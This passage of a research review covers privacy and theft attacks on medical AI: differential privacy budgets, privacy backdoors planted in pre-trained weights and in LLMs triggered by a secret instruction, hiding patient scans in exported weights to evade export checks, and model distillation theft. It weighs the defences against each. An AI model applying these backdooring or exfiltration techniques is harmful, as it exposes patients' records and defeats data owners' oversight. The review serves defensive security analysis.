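A hospital that needs to train more than a linear classifier can add noise during training, as differential privacy requires. The difficulty is how much. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, argue that developers usually choose the amount with an unrealistically powerful attacker in mind, and lose accuracy for no good reason. They compared three attackers:

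- The worst-case attacker already has the image in question and only has to match it to the model.
- The relaxed attacker doesn't have the image, but has a perfect tool that either reconstructs it exactly or fails. They only have to decide which has happened.
- The realistic attacker knows little more than the size of the images and has to reconstruct them. This attacker runs the central server in a federated learning project and can choose the model's design and training settings.

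For the first two, the team calculated an upper bound on the share of images at risk. For the third, they ran a known attack and counted an image as recovered if its structural similarity to the original was above 80%.

They used three datasets: RadImageNet, with more than 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images; HAM10000, with about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions; and a set of 131 CT scans of the liver. For RadImageNet and HAM10000, the performance scores in the table are a correlation between predictions and true labels, where 0% is equivalent to guessing. For the liver scans, they are the overlap between the predicted and real tumour. A smaller privacy budget, ε, means more noise.

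| | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 20 (RadImageNet: 32) | ε = 10⁹ (RadImageNet: 10¹²) | No differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet: performance | 65.0% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 71.8% |
| RadImageNet: worst-case ceiling | 0.00% | 0.04% | 13.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Skin lesions: performance | 15.6% | 37.5% | 42.8% | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| Skin lesions: worst-case ceiling | 0.03% | 1.2% | 22.3% | 100% | 100% |
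| Liver tumours: performance | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 29.7% | 28.4% |
| Liver tumours: worst-case ceiling | 1.7% | 18.0% | 74.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Images recovered by the realistic attacker (all three datasets) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Strict privacy budgets reduced performance only slightly on the large dataset but severely on the small one. At ε = 1, the liver model could hardly find a tumour. At medium budgets, the upper bound on attack success was much lower for the relaxed attacker than for the worst-case one, for example 0.8% instead of 22.3% for skin lesions at ε = 20.

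A privacy budget of a billion guarantees no protection, as the 100% ceilings show. Surprisingly, the realistic attacker still recovered no images at that budget (fourth column). The models performed about as well as those trained without noise.

This seems to be because an attacker needs far more information to reconstruct most of an image correctly than to infer membership, which is a single yes-or-no bit. Even slight noise can spoil the fine detail of one patient's contribution, but it largely averages out over thousands of training steps, so the model still learns what a tumour looks like.

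The privacy budget can be too loose. At ε = 10¹⁵, the attacker recovered 39% of the liver scans with at most 10% error. This attack was unusually strong because the attacker had set the model to train on one image at a time. With RadImageNet's normal batches of 3,328 images, the attacker could recover fewer than 5% of the images even without differential privacy.

Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent, since adding a little noise barely reduces model performance. They also warn that their result doesn't justify an arbitrarily large privacy budget, because future attacks could come closer to the theoretical limit on attack success.

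The case for loose privacy budgets also depends on their view that membership inference has very little practical relevance. Knolle and colleagues, whose later audit shares an author with this study, treat it as a serious threat to some patients. If simply being in a hospital's training data reveals a patient's diagnosis, the hospital would need a much stricter budget, and would have to accept a less accurate model or find more data.

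Differential privacy during training limits what the weights reveal about the training records, but it does not protect patients whose scans the model processes later, because the encoder computes each new patient's embedding directly from that patient's scan. Bajar and colleagues' matching attack works on people whose scans were not in the training data, so a hospital has to guard stored embeddings as carefully as the scans themselves.

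## Models altered so that they leak the hospital's own data

A dishonest supplier can alter a pre-trained model so that any records a hospital later trains it on become much easier to recover. This can expose patients even if the hospital's training data and code are clean.

Two papers, published within weeks of each other, introduced the idea of altering a pre-trained model so that it leaks the data it is later fine-tuned on. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered the starting weights to make membership inference more accurate. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, made a model copy whole training examples into its weights. Earlier attacks required access to the victim's fine-tuning data, which is hard to get when a developer curates its own. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey,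 credits Wen and colleagues with shifting the attack from the fine-tuning data to the pre-trained weights.

### Widening the gap between members and non-members

Membership inference relies on a gap in confidence that is tiny for most patients. In Wen and colleagues' attack, the attacker enlarges this gap for chosen records, such as scans from a data breach. The attacker takes an unaltered public model and trains it to do unusually badly on those records, while also training it on ordinary data to keep it useful. If the hospital later fine-tunes the model on one of the chosen records, the error on that record drops sharply, while the error stays high on those the hospital doesn't have.

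The ordinary scan in the earlier worked example had mean log-odds of 2.0 in models trained with it and 1.9 in models trained without it, which gave an AUC of 0.56. If tampering lowered the 1.9 to 0 and changed nothing else, the AUC would rise to Φ(2.0 ÷ 0.707), or 0.998.

For language models, it worked better for the attacker to do the reverse and make the model memorise the listed records in advance. Fine-tuning then reinforces the records that are in the hospital's data and weakens the model's memory of the others.

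| Model and fine-tuning data | Members detected at 1% false positives (honest → tampered) | AUC (honest → tampered) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, everyday photographs | 18.8% → 50.3% | 0.74 → 0.93 |
| GPT-Neo, encyclopedia text with personal details added | 4.9% → 87.4% | 0.86 → 0.995 |
| ClinicalBERT, hospital notes with invented patients added | 2.4% → 93.3% | 0.52 → 0.99 |

In the clinical test, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned ClinicalBERT on notes from MIMIC-IV. They added 150 invented records, each linking a made-up name to a rare disease, and the attacker had listed 75 of them in advance. The records were short and similar, and the team's standard set-up repeated each one ten times, which makes memorisation easier. But the untampered model did barely better than guessing under the same conditions, so the tampering accounts for nearly all of the difference. If 1 in 100 candidates had been in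 the training data, a positive result would be correct about 2% of the time with the untampered model and 49% of the time with the tampered one.

The attacker doesn't need to list every record. In the GPT-Neo experiment, the attack also detected 66.4% of similar records that were not on the list.

Performance tests would not have revealed the tampering. CLIP lost less than two percentage points of accuracy before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards. The tampered ClinicalBERT predicted hospital notes far better than the untampered one before fine-tuning, so a hospital that compared the two would have chosen the tampered model. Its better predictions were probably due to the attacker's additional training on such notes.

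### Units that capture a single record

Feng and Tramèr describe an attacker who tries to recover the training records themselves. A neural network contains many small units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and responds only if the total exceeds a threshold. The attacker sets some units to respond very rarely. When a training example activates one of them, fine-tuning changes the unit's weights by the example multiplied by some number, and changes its threshold by that same number. Dividing the first change by the second gives back the example.

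In this design, the first update is large enough to switch the unit off permanently, so later examples don't obscure the captured one as they ordinarily would. The captured example stays in the weights through thousands of further training steps, and an attacker who obtains the finished model can recover it by comparing those weights with the original model's.

Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of examples from a vision transformer and a BERT model, including recognisable grey versions of photographs and nearly perfect copies of sentences. None of the data was medical. The tampering reduced accuracy, and the published results come only from training runs in which the model didn't break down.

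The attack may work poorly on many clinical models. A unit switches off only if the model misclassifies the example that activated it, which has a probability of about 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is the number of classes. That is 99% with 100 classes, but only 50% for a model that chooses between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Units that stay on can ruin the model, so Feng and Tramèr used fewer units than there were classes. A model that picks one of many diagnoses would be an easier target.

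This attacker generally needs the finished model's weights. Feng and Tramèr recovered a whole image from a small network using only queries, fewer than 10,000 of them, but they didn't do this with the larger models. Queries were enough for perfect membership inference, in which the attacker prepares a unit that responds to only one chosen record and later checks whether training has changed that unit.

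### Later attacks on language models

An attacker can now recover text from a large language model just by querying it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, trained models to repeat the queries in their training data when given a secret instruction. After a victim fine-tuned such a model on 5,000 new examples, the same instruction made it output queries from those examples. For a 7-billion-parameter model, tampering raised the share of queries recovered word for word from 9.1% to 39.6%. The highest share for any model was 76.3%, or 94.9% if the attacker knew the first word of every query.

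The study used general and financial questions, but a hospital that fine-tunes a model to summarise notes faces the same danger, because each query contains a patient's note. The attack depends on training the model to predict the queries as well as the answers, which was the default in a popular training framework. Training only on the answers should weaken the attack, although answers can contain patient details too. The attack also needed on the order of 100,000 queries in the published tests.

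The tampered models scored as well as unaltered ones on general benchmarks. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that a developer could sometimes expose the tampering by asking a model for its training data in different words, but this did not work on a version with a less natural secret instruction. More passes over the fine-tuning data could make the leak worse.

*From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea of capturing single examples to federated fine-tuning. A malicious central server sends one hospital an altered adapter, a small add-on that the hospital trains while most of the model stays fixed. The adapter contains special units, each meant to capture one record. Federated systems often let the server see only the sum of all the hospitals' updates, but the attack gets around this by making the other hospitals contribute almost nothing to the sum.

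The tests included emrQA, a set of questions about clinical records. Across four language models, the attack recovered 69–80% of the targeted participant's 800 examples. The recovered text was nearly exact with a simple training method, while with AdamW, a more common one, it kept much of the meaning but had some words replaced. In a non-medical example, a recovered passage about Beyoncé kept most of its facts but misspelled her name as "Beyoncy".

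The attacker needs sample text to prepare the adapter, but the text doesn't have to come from hospitals. With GPT-2, the attack recovered 53–57% of the clinical examples when the attacker had only public health questions, and 58–65% with only general-knowledge questions. Recovery tended to be higher with the general-knowledge questions, although Shi and colleagues suggest that medical text transfers better.

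These results may overstate the risk from a downloaded checkpoint. The server received the hospital's update after a single pass over the data, but a hospital that adapts a checkpoint usually makes several passes and keeps the resulting weights. The altered adapter also contained repeated rows of weights and unusual starting values, which Shi and colleagues say a defender could screen for. No published test appears to cover a tampered medical image encoder, such as the one in the pneumonia example.

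A model's program code can cause a similar leak. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes malicious code supplied with a model that finds data such as phone and social security numbers during fine-tuning and makes the model memorise them. Training on the hospital's own machines doesn't prevent this, since the attacker later retrieves the secrets through ordinary queries. A hospital can avoid this attack by running only code it has reviewed, but it can't review a file of weights in the same way.

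### How adaptation and differential privacy change the risk

The share of members that Wen and colleagues' attack detects depends heavily on how the hospital adapts the model. The table shows this share at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Model and adaptation method | Honest model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, full fine-tuning | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| CLIP, linear probing | 2.4% | 32.4% |
| GPT-Neo, full fine-tuning | 4.9% | 87.4% |
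| GPT-Neo, LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-Neo, LoRA with weights stored in 8 bits | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-Neo, LoRA with weights stored in 4 bits | 1.6% | 4.9% |

Linear probing prevented the reconstruction of training images in the sixteen-model study, but it only weakens this attack. The tampered encoder probably gives the listed records unusual embeddings, so even a linear classifier has to adjust to them. The classifier in this test had 1,000 classes and therefore far more weights than the pneumonia classifier, which has only 769 and may leak less.

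Linear probing should fully block the units that capture records, because it leaves the encoder unchanged. It doesn't block the version of the attack that checks for one chosen record, which Feng and Tramèr demonstrated on networks whose main layers stayed fixed.

Limiting what the service reveals helps less. Wen and colleagues' attack still detected 44.8% of members when the attacker could see only the five highest probabilities for each word. It also remained effective after 20,000 steps of fine-tuning.

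Differential privacy with a strict budget protects patients even if the supplier altered the starting weights to leak data, because the guarantee holds for any starting model fixed before training. The detection limit given earlier for ε = 1 therefore still applies.

Loose differential privacy budgets are much riskier with an untrusted model. Developers often choose them because known attacks reveal far less than the theoretical limit. Feng and Tramèr's tampered models leaked close to that limit, so they consider budgets such as ε > 8 unsafe when the supplier isn't trustworthy. Their result concerns whether an attacker can tell that a record was in the training data, so it doesn't contradict Ziller and colleagues' finding that very little noise stopped image reconstruction. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced leakage but often made their language models much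 less useful.

### Patient scans carried out in an exported model

The person who trains the model can be the attacker. Some health organisations let outside researchers train models on patient scans inside a secure data environment. The researchers are allowed to take the finished model out, but not the scans. A dishonest researcher can store the scans in the model's file and recover them outside.

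Li, Ayache and Delingette (2025), in *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack*, tested this with abdominal CT scans and brain MRI scans. They compressed the scans with a neural network and put the result in the file of a model that outlines organs or tumours. The compressed CT scans were about 67 times smaller than ordinary lossless files. A model of about 300 MB could carry at least 100 scans. The recovered images were hard to tell from the originals and good enough to train another model for the same task.

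*High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (Thellier, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented a version that is harder to remove. It turns each image into 512 numbers and uses them as some of the model's weights. At full capacity, a 30 MB model could hold 99 brain scans of 153 slices each. The recovered images were approximate. With a tenth of the weights used for storage, their structural similarity to the originals was 83% for brain MRI, 64% for chest X-rays and 53% for abdominal CT.

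Thellier and colleagues compare their 1,641 images, at a tenth of capacity, with 67 brain images for the compression attack, but the two counts seem to use different units. Judging by the file sizes in the earlier study, the 67 are whole scans, whereas 1,641 slices make up about 11 brain scans. The newer attack's main advantage is therefore that its images survive attempts to remove them.

#### What export checks missed

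| Check or measure | Compression attack | Weight replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model on its official task | No loss of performance | Small loss, at most 3.1 points |
| Look for an unusually large file | 100 scans fit in under 500 MB, less than some common models | No increase in size |
| Compare weight statistics with a clean model | No measurable difference | Very small difference |
| Fine-tune the model before export | Image quality fell sharply | Brain image similarity fell from 83% to 68% |
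| Remove small weights or store weights less precisely | Image quality collapsed | Image quality fell gradually |

A performance test does catch cruder attempts. An older method that makes a classifier memorise images cut its diagnostic AUC on chest X-rays from 0.759 to 0.486. The statistical comparison made the defender's task easier than it would be in practice, since a data owner seldom has a clean copy of the same model.

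Adding random noise to the trained weights made the compressed scans unreadable. But an attacker who expected the noise could store the scans in a form that withstood it and took up much more space. A model of about 626 MB could then hold only 4 CT scans or 42 MRI scans. Enough noise to make those scans unreadable too would have damaged the model. Noise added after training doesn't provide the guarantee described earlier, although Li, Ayache and Delingette call it a basic form of differential privacy.

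They recommended that the data owner review the training code, fine-tune the model and block its export if any weights fail to change. They believed this would make it impossible to hide compressed scans in the weights. The 2026 study, which all three co-wrote, shows that brief fine-tuning isn't enough against the newer attack. Longer fine-tuning might remove more of the hidden data, but the data owner also has to preserve the model's performance.

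Differentially private training, which Thellier and colleagues did not test, would also leave the scans exposed in the newer attack. It limits only what training adds to the weights, and the scans are already there before training begins. To prevent this, the data owner would have to supply the starting weights as well as run the training.

Checking what researchers import into the secure environment may therefore be more useful than checking what they export. The newer attack uses a compression network trained elsewhere, which the attacker has to bring in. Li, Ayache and Delingette advise data owners to verify the origin and purpose of every imported model. An attacker could instead train the compression network inside the environment, but would then have to export the part that restores the images, which would make the exported file larger and easier to notice.

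Thellier and colleagues also suggest rearranging a model's weights before export. Reordering a network's units along with their connections does not change its predictions, but an attacker who expects the hidden numbers in a fixed order would no longer know where to find them. No one has tested this suggestion, or whether the blurrier recovered scans could identify a patient.

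## Model theft by query and by copying weights

An attacker can steal a clinical model by querying it and training an imitation on its answers, or by copying the file that holds its weights. Neither method requires altering the model or seeing its training data.

### Training a copy on another model's answers

Theft by query has three steps:

1. The thief collects inputs, such as public chest X-rays. They don't need labels.
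2. The thief sends these inputs to the model and saves its answers.
3. The thief trains a new model to give the same answers to the same inputs.

A thief can copy a model by training a new one on its outputs, which avoids paying radiologists to label the training data. This method, called distillation, is theft when the model's owner hasn't agreed to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that developers also routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

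A public encoder can make the job much smaller. The linear-probe classifier in the pneumonia example computes *p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), which rearranges to:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *w* · *h* + *b*

The thief can compute *h* for any scan with the downloaded encoder, and the hospital's server supplies *p*. Each query therefore gives one equation in 769 unknowns, so 769 suitable scans would in principle reveal the whole classifier. Rounding makes this harder, because an answer of "0.87" could stand for any log-odds from 1.86 to 1.95. The thief would need extra queries and would get only an approximate copy. If the server returned just "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", the thief would need more queries still.

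### Agreement with the original is not accuracy

A copy's agreement is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the original, and its accuracy is the share on which it gives the right answer. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and a copy agrees with it on 80. The copy could get between 70 and 90 right, depending on how many of the original's 10 mistakes it repeats.

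A thief who wants to sell a diagnostic product needs an accurate model, but one who wants to rehearse attacks on the original needs a copy that gives the same outputs as the original, including its mistakes.

*Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (Raj, Swaika and colleagues, 2025) reports both the accuracy of copied models and how often they agree with the original. One target model classifies lung ultrasound images as COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia or healthy with 89.9% accuracy. Of three copies, the one that agreed with the target most often (71.2%) had the lowest accuracy (63.9%). It recognised only 33% of the COVID-19 images, compared with 83% for the original. About half the images in the dataset are healthy, so a model that labelled every image healthy would be about 50% accurate.

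### The gallbladder-cancer model

Copies of Raj and colleagues' other target, RadFormer, did better. RadFormer labels gallbladder ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant. The simulated thief could send 5,000 queries and see only the top label for each, not the probabilities.

The queries came from 64 public ultrasound videos with 15,800 frames. The team's method, QueryWise, first trains a copy on the 5,000 answers. It then uses that copy to help predict labels for the remaining frames, and trains the final copy on both sets. QueryWise was more accurate than simpler methods in all five comparisons, by 1 to 6 percentage points.

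| | Accuracy | Cancers detected | Non-cancers correctly ruled out | Agreement with RadFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadFormer | 90% | 93% | 90% | |
| Most accurate copy | 77% | 90% | 76% | 77% |
| Copy with the highest agreement | 73% | 81% | 79% | 80% |
| Radiologist A | 70% | 71% | 87% | |
| Radiologist B | 68% | 73% | 81% | |

The test by Raj and colleagues was too small to establish that the copy outperforms the radiologists, though they present its lead as a significant achievement. The percentages are consistent with 122 images for the models and 120 for the radiologists, whose scores come from an earlier study. With those counts, the best copy got 94 images right and Radiologist A got 84, a difference of 7 percentage points with a margin of error of about 11 points.

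The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the full dataset has nearly six images per patient, so the 122 test images may come from only about 20 people. The team also tested 11 copies, and the best of them will look good partly by luck. The median copy scored 70%, the same as Radiologist A.

The copy's lead also depends on how accuracy is defined. The reported accuracy must cover all three labels, because some scores are lower than both the detection rate and the ruling-out rate, which is impossible for a yes-or-no question. If the only question is whether the image shows cancer, the figures imply accuracies of about 81% for the copy, 82% for Radiologist A and 78% for Radiologist B. The copy caught more cancers than either radiologist but also raised more false alarms.

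The gap between the copy and RadFormer is easier to trust. It amounts to 16 of the 122 images, so the copy is clearly worse, though it needed no expert labelling. A real thief's copy might be worse still, because overlapping teams of researchers published the videos and RadFormer's training images, and the videos may resemble those images more than an outsider's images would.

### Defences that alter the answers

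A model's owner can try to spoil a copy by changing the answers used to train it. Raj and colleagues tested three such defences. Maximum Angular Deviation distorts the model's probabilities so that training on them pushes the copy's weights in the wrong direction. Gradient Redirection pushes the weights in a direction the owner chooses. Adaptive Misinformation gives misleading answers only to inputs that look unlike the model's usual data.

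The team used a simplified version of RadFormer because the defences couldn't run on the full one. The table gives the accuracy of the defended model and of copies made using three methods of choosing queries.

| | No defence | Maximum Angular Deviation | Adaptive Misinformation | Gradient Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended model | 89.3% | 80.3% | 88.5% | 86.9% |
| Copy, random queries | 75.4% | 78.7% | 62.3% | 69.7% |
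| Copy, queries it finds hardest | 74.6% | 64.8% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Copy, varied queries | 70.5% | 72.1% | 73.0% | 79.5% |

No defence weakened all three copies, and five of the nine defended results were higher than the undefended ones. Chance could explain most of the changes in a test this small. Adaptive Misinformation had the clearest effect, lowering the random-query copy's score by 13 points while losing about one correct diagnosis in 122. But a thief could get around it by choosing varied queries.

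Defences like these are poorly suited to a service that returns only a label. Distorting the probabilities achieves nothing if the top label stays the same, so the defence can work only by giving some wrong diagnoses. With Maximum Angular Deviation, the model gave about 11 fewer correct answers in 122. Adaptive Misinformation limits its wrong answers to unusual inputs, but a real patient with an unusual scan could receive one.

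### Copying a report-writing model with everyday photographs

An attacker may not need medical images to copy a medical model. *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (Shen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, ADA-STEAL, that copied CheXagent, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes chest X-ray reports. The attack started with 500 small photographs of everyday things and used 1,500 queries in total.

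CheXagent will write a radiology report about a photograph of a mushroom, but its reports on such photographs are repetitive and seldom mention disease, so a copy trained on them learns little. The ADA-STEAL attack gets more varied reports in a loop. The attacker trains a first copy on the repetitive reports and uses a freely available language model to generate descriptions of normal and abnormal chest X-rays. The attacker then uses the first copy to compute faint noise that, when added to a photograph, should produce such a description. The attacker sends the altered photographs to CheXagent and trains on the new reports. With noise added, one photograph of a mushroom produced a report of an enlarged heart and low lung volumes.

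Shen and colleagues made two copies, one using CheXagent's own architecture and the other using IDEFICS, a general image-text model with 9 billion parameters. The table lists the copies' RadGraph scores, which measure how well the findings in a generated report match those in a radiologist's report on the same X-ray.

| | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-Ray |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | 20.7 | 26.1 |
| CheXagent architecture, before the attack | 0.6 | 0.5 |
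| CheXagent architecture, after the attack | 18.7 (90% of the original) | 25.8 (99%) |
| IDEFICS, before the attack | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| IDEFICS, after the attack | 15.6 (75%) | 19.4 (74%) |

These scores measure accuracy, not how often the copy agrees with CheXagent. A copy that reaches 99% of CheXagent's score may still write different reports, because CheXagent's own scores are low enough that the two models could often make different mistakes.

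Measures of wording are even less useful. When Shen and colleagues attacked another medical model, Med-Flamingo, the copy scored 34% higher than the original on a measure of shared wording with radiologists' reports, but its RadGraph score was only 44% of the original's. IDEFICS had scored higher than Med-Flamingo on wording even before the attack.

#### Does a shared base help the thief?

The copy with CheXagent's architecture scored much closer to the original than the IDEFICS copy did. A thief may therefore benefit from building on the same public base as the victim, but the experiment can't establish this. The first copy was CheXagent itself with its clinically trained language model replaced by an ordinary open one, so it seems to have kept the part that reads images, which CheXagent's developers had adapted to medical scans. The IDEFICS copy lacked that part and also differed in design,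 size and earlier training.

So the stronger copy did rely on some medical data, even though the thief's queries contained none. Its advantage could come from the medical image training, the matching architecture or both. That advantage reversed on a measure of similar meaning, where the IDEFICS copy reached 92% of CheXagent's score on MIMIC-CXR and the other copy 84%. Shen and colleagues see no clear winner between the architectures.

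A fairer test would give two thieves the same architecture and start only one of them from the victim's public base. For now, the arithmetic of the 769 numbers is the better argument that a shared base helps, and it applies when a hospital leaves a public encoder unchanged. A vendor that builds a report-writing model around an unchanged public medical encoder would also give a thief much the same head start as the stronger copy had.

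Shen and colleagues tested no defences. They point out that existing ones, which add noise to a model's predictions, don't suit generated text and that medical reports have to remain truthful.

### Stealing the weight file

*Protecting Copyright of Medical Pre-trained Language Models* (Kong and Chen, 2024) distinguishes extracting a model by querying it from copying its parameters directly. An attacker who copies the parameters doesn't need to query the model or train a new one, and the copy gives the same answer as the original to every input.

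The thief could be an intruder, an employee or a customer. *ActiveMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2025) describes a licensed user who illegally redistributes a model for profit. When vendors install models on hospitals' own machines, often to protect patient privacy, the model file can be stolen from more places.

Either kind of theft gives the thief the benefit of the owner's investment and a private model to study without leaving traces in the owner's logs. Wang and Luan list several attacks that a stolen model makes possible, including model inversion, recovery of training data and the design of misleading inputs.

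The danger to patients in the training data depends on the kind of theft. A copied weight file contains everything the original memorised. A copy made by query contains only what came through in the answers. For the gallbladder model, each answer was one of three labels, so 5,000 answers carry at most:

5,000 × log₂ 3 ≈ 7,900 bits, or about 1 kilobyte

That's far too little to hold a patient's ultrasound image. Such a copy is more useful for practising attacks on the original, although neither Raj and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer from one to the other. A model that writes text reveals much more with each answer. If it repeats a memorised sentence about a patient, the thief's copy can learn that sentence too.

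Theft can also harm patients who have no connection with the original model. A hospital that bought the COVID-19 copy would have a tool that misses two thirds of COVID-19 images, and could not tell this from the tool's name or price.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

Watermarks and fingerprints can help an owner prove theft, but they don't prevent it. *RandMark* (2026) explains that a watermark is information the owner embeds by changing the model's parameters, whereas a fingerprint is an identifier computed from the model and compared with that of a suspect model. Researchers who work on language models often call embedded signals "fingerprints" as well.

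Many watermarks are backdoors that the owner plants on purpose. The owner sends a trigger to a suspect service and checks for the expected odd response. This works because backdoors persist, although the same persistence is a problem for hospitals when a backdoor is malicious. A hospital that scans a licensed model for backdoors may detect the owner's watermark and have no easy way to tell it from an attack.

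#### Survival after fine-tuning

Kong and Chen's watermark makes a medical language model treat a few uncommon words as if they were particular medical terms. They added it to the biomedical model BioBERT and fine-tuned the watermarked model on eight datasets. The watermark responded in 82% to nearly 100% of checks. Models without it responded in fewer than 40%, so the researchers set 40% as the threshold for an accusation of theft. The watermark lowered performance by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

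Resetting the layer that stores word embeddings removed the watermark, but accuracy on medical questions fell to 4%, from about 29% in the watermarked model. Blending the model with ordinary BERT reduced accuracy less. On the task of finding medical terms in text, blending left the watermark at 43%, barely above the threshold.

*StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) watermarks models that outline organs or tumours by hiding the mark in the model's confidence. A trigger shifts the probabilities slightly without moving the outline, and software that explains the model's output then reveals a scannable QR code. Fine-tuning three watermarked colonoscopy models on a quarter of their training data reduced detection from 82–98% to 70–77%. The lower range is weaker than it sounds, because guessing seems to score about 50%. Detection was 51% in a test with an extremely faint mark.

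This method also fails if the suspect service returns only the finished outline, because the mark is in the probabilities. Yu and colleagues argue that medical services often provide these probabilities. The detector can also mistake ordinary features of medical images for the trigger. When the trigger was a black border, it wrongly reported a trigger in 43–56% of clean colonoscopy images, many of which have dark edges.

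Results for watermarks and fingerprints in general models are encouraging. Chistyakova and Pautov report that their watermark for image encoders remains detectable after fine-tuning for a new task. However, they embed it in the model's internal representations, which a thief's product might never expose. *FPEdit* (2025) presents a language-model fingerprint that worked more than 95% of the time after fine-tuning on unrelated financial text. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) avoids rare triggers by placing a statistical pattern in a model's answers on a whole subject. In one test, a pattern in answers about health survived instruction tuning.

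#### Survival after copying by query

There is much less evidence about copying by query. A copy can inherit a watermark only if the thief's queries happen to elicit it. Kong and Chen found their watermark in copies that had trained for five passes over the stolen answers, and they argue that a thief who wants good performance has to train the copy at least that long. An older watermark that relied on very rare words disappeared completely.

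Their result may not hold for small thefts. Each trigger word appears at most 10 times in 100 million tokens of medical text. If a thief sent 5,000 notes of 200 tokens each, or a million tokens in total, a given trigger would appear at most 0.1 times on average. Yu and colleagues leave copying by query to future work.

*X-Mark* (2026) protects medical datasets rather than models. It marks the images in a dataset so that the owner can later test whether someone trained a model on them. This could expose a company that used a hospital's scans without permission, but it wouldn't directly help against a thief who copies a model by querying it with their own images.

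### What large-scale copying means for medical vendors

Companies that sell general AI models say that theft by query already happens on an industrial scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic said that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

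Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations in a joint advisory in September. They named six companies and described distillation as the core of those companies' development strategy. They say DeepSeek copied skills including specialised legal work. Both accounts come from interested parties, a competitor and a rival government, but they suggest that theft by query also happens outside the laboratory.

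Medical vendors would have trouble spotting a theft by the number of queries. The gallbladder experiment used 5,000, and a hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day would send that many in 25 days of normal work. The campaigns against Claude involved about 3,200 times as many exchanges, averaging roughly 670 per account. At that rate, 5,000 queries would need only eight accounts.

Not all the defences that AI companies favour work in medicine. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), attributes the drop to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. Similar restrictions might help a vendor whose clinical chatbot shows its reasoning, but they can't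 protect a classifier that returns only a label such as "malignant".

NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect copying. If a clinical service wrongly suspected a clinician, a patient would get a wrong result that looked normal. Blocking the account would be safer, because the clinician would know they hadn't received an answer.

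## Access control and query monitoring

A vendor must control the server that runs a model to be able to block suspicious accounts. With that control, it can also decide who may query the model, what the answers contain, how many queries each user may send and who can read the weight file. It can log queries and search the log for signs of an attack. These controls can make model theft much slower, but they do less against membership inference and don't protect a model whose weights are already public.

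### Who may query the model

Goh and colleagues recommend that hospitals verify each user's identity before a query reaches a clinical language model, and give the model access only to the data and functions its task requires. Hospitals should also keep users' sessions separate. Aroua and colleagues warn that a shared assistant may otherwise reveal details from an earlier conversation about a different patient.

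A login blocks people without an account, but it doesn't stop a dishonest user. Knolle and colleagues note that anyone posing as a legitimate user could run their membership inference attack. A hospital employee could run it from their own account.

A hospital could accept only scans that come from its own image archive and belong to a current examination. Someone with a stolen password then couldn't upload a scan from a data breach or thousands of public X-rays. This would block many published attacks, which assume the attacker chooses the input. A vendor's website that accepts uploads from many clinics can't easily do the same.

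### What each answer contains

Hiding the model's confidence is not enough to prevent membership inference, as the distinctive scan from the earlier example shows. Its mean log-odds are 2.0 in models trained with it and 1.0 in the others. The table shows what an attacker can learn from one answer about that scan.

| Answer from the service | Chance if the model trained on the scan | Chance if it didn't | Ratio |
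|---|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia: 0.87" | 7% | 1.4% | 5 |
| "Pneumonia: 0.9" (rounded to one decimal place) | 67% | 7% | 9.5 |
| "Pneumonia" (no score) | Almost 100% | 98% | 1.02 |
| "Pneumonia" for an altered copy of the scan (no score) | 84% | 16% | 5.3 |

Rounding doesn't help here. The ratio for 0.9 is higher only because that answer also covers scores above 0.87, which are more typical of members. Removing the score makes an ordinary query almost useless to the attacker, because the model nearly always recognises this pneumonia, whether or not it was trained on the scan. But the attacker can add noise to the scan first. The last row assumes that the noise lowers the log-odds by 1.5, which leaves most models trained on the scan just above the threshold for "pneumonia" and most others just below it.

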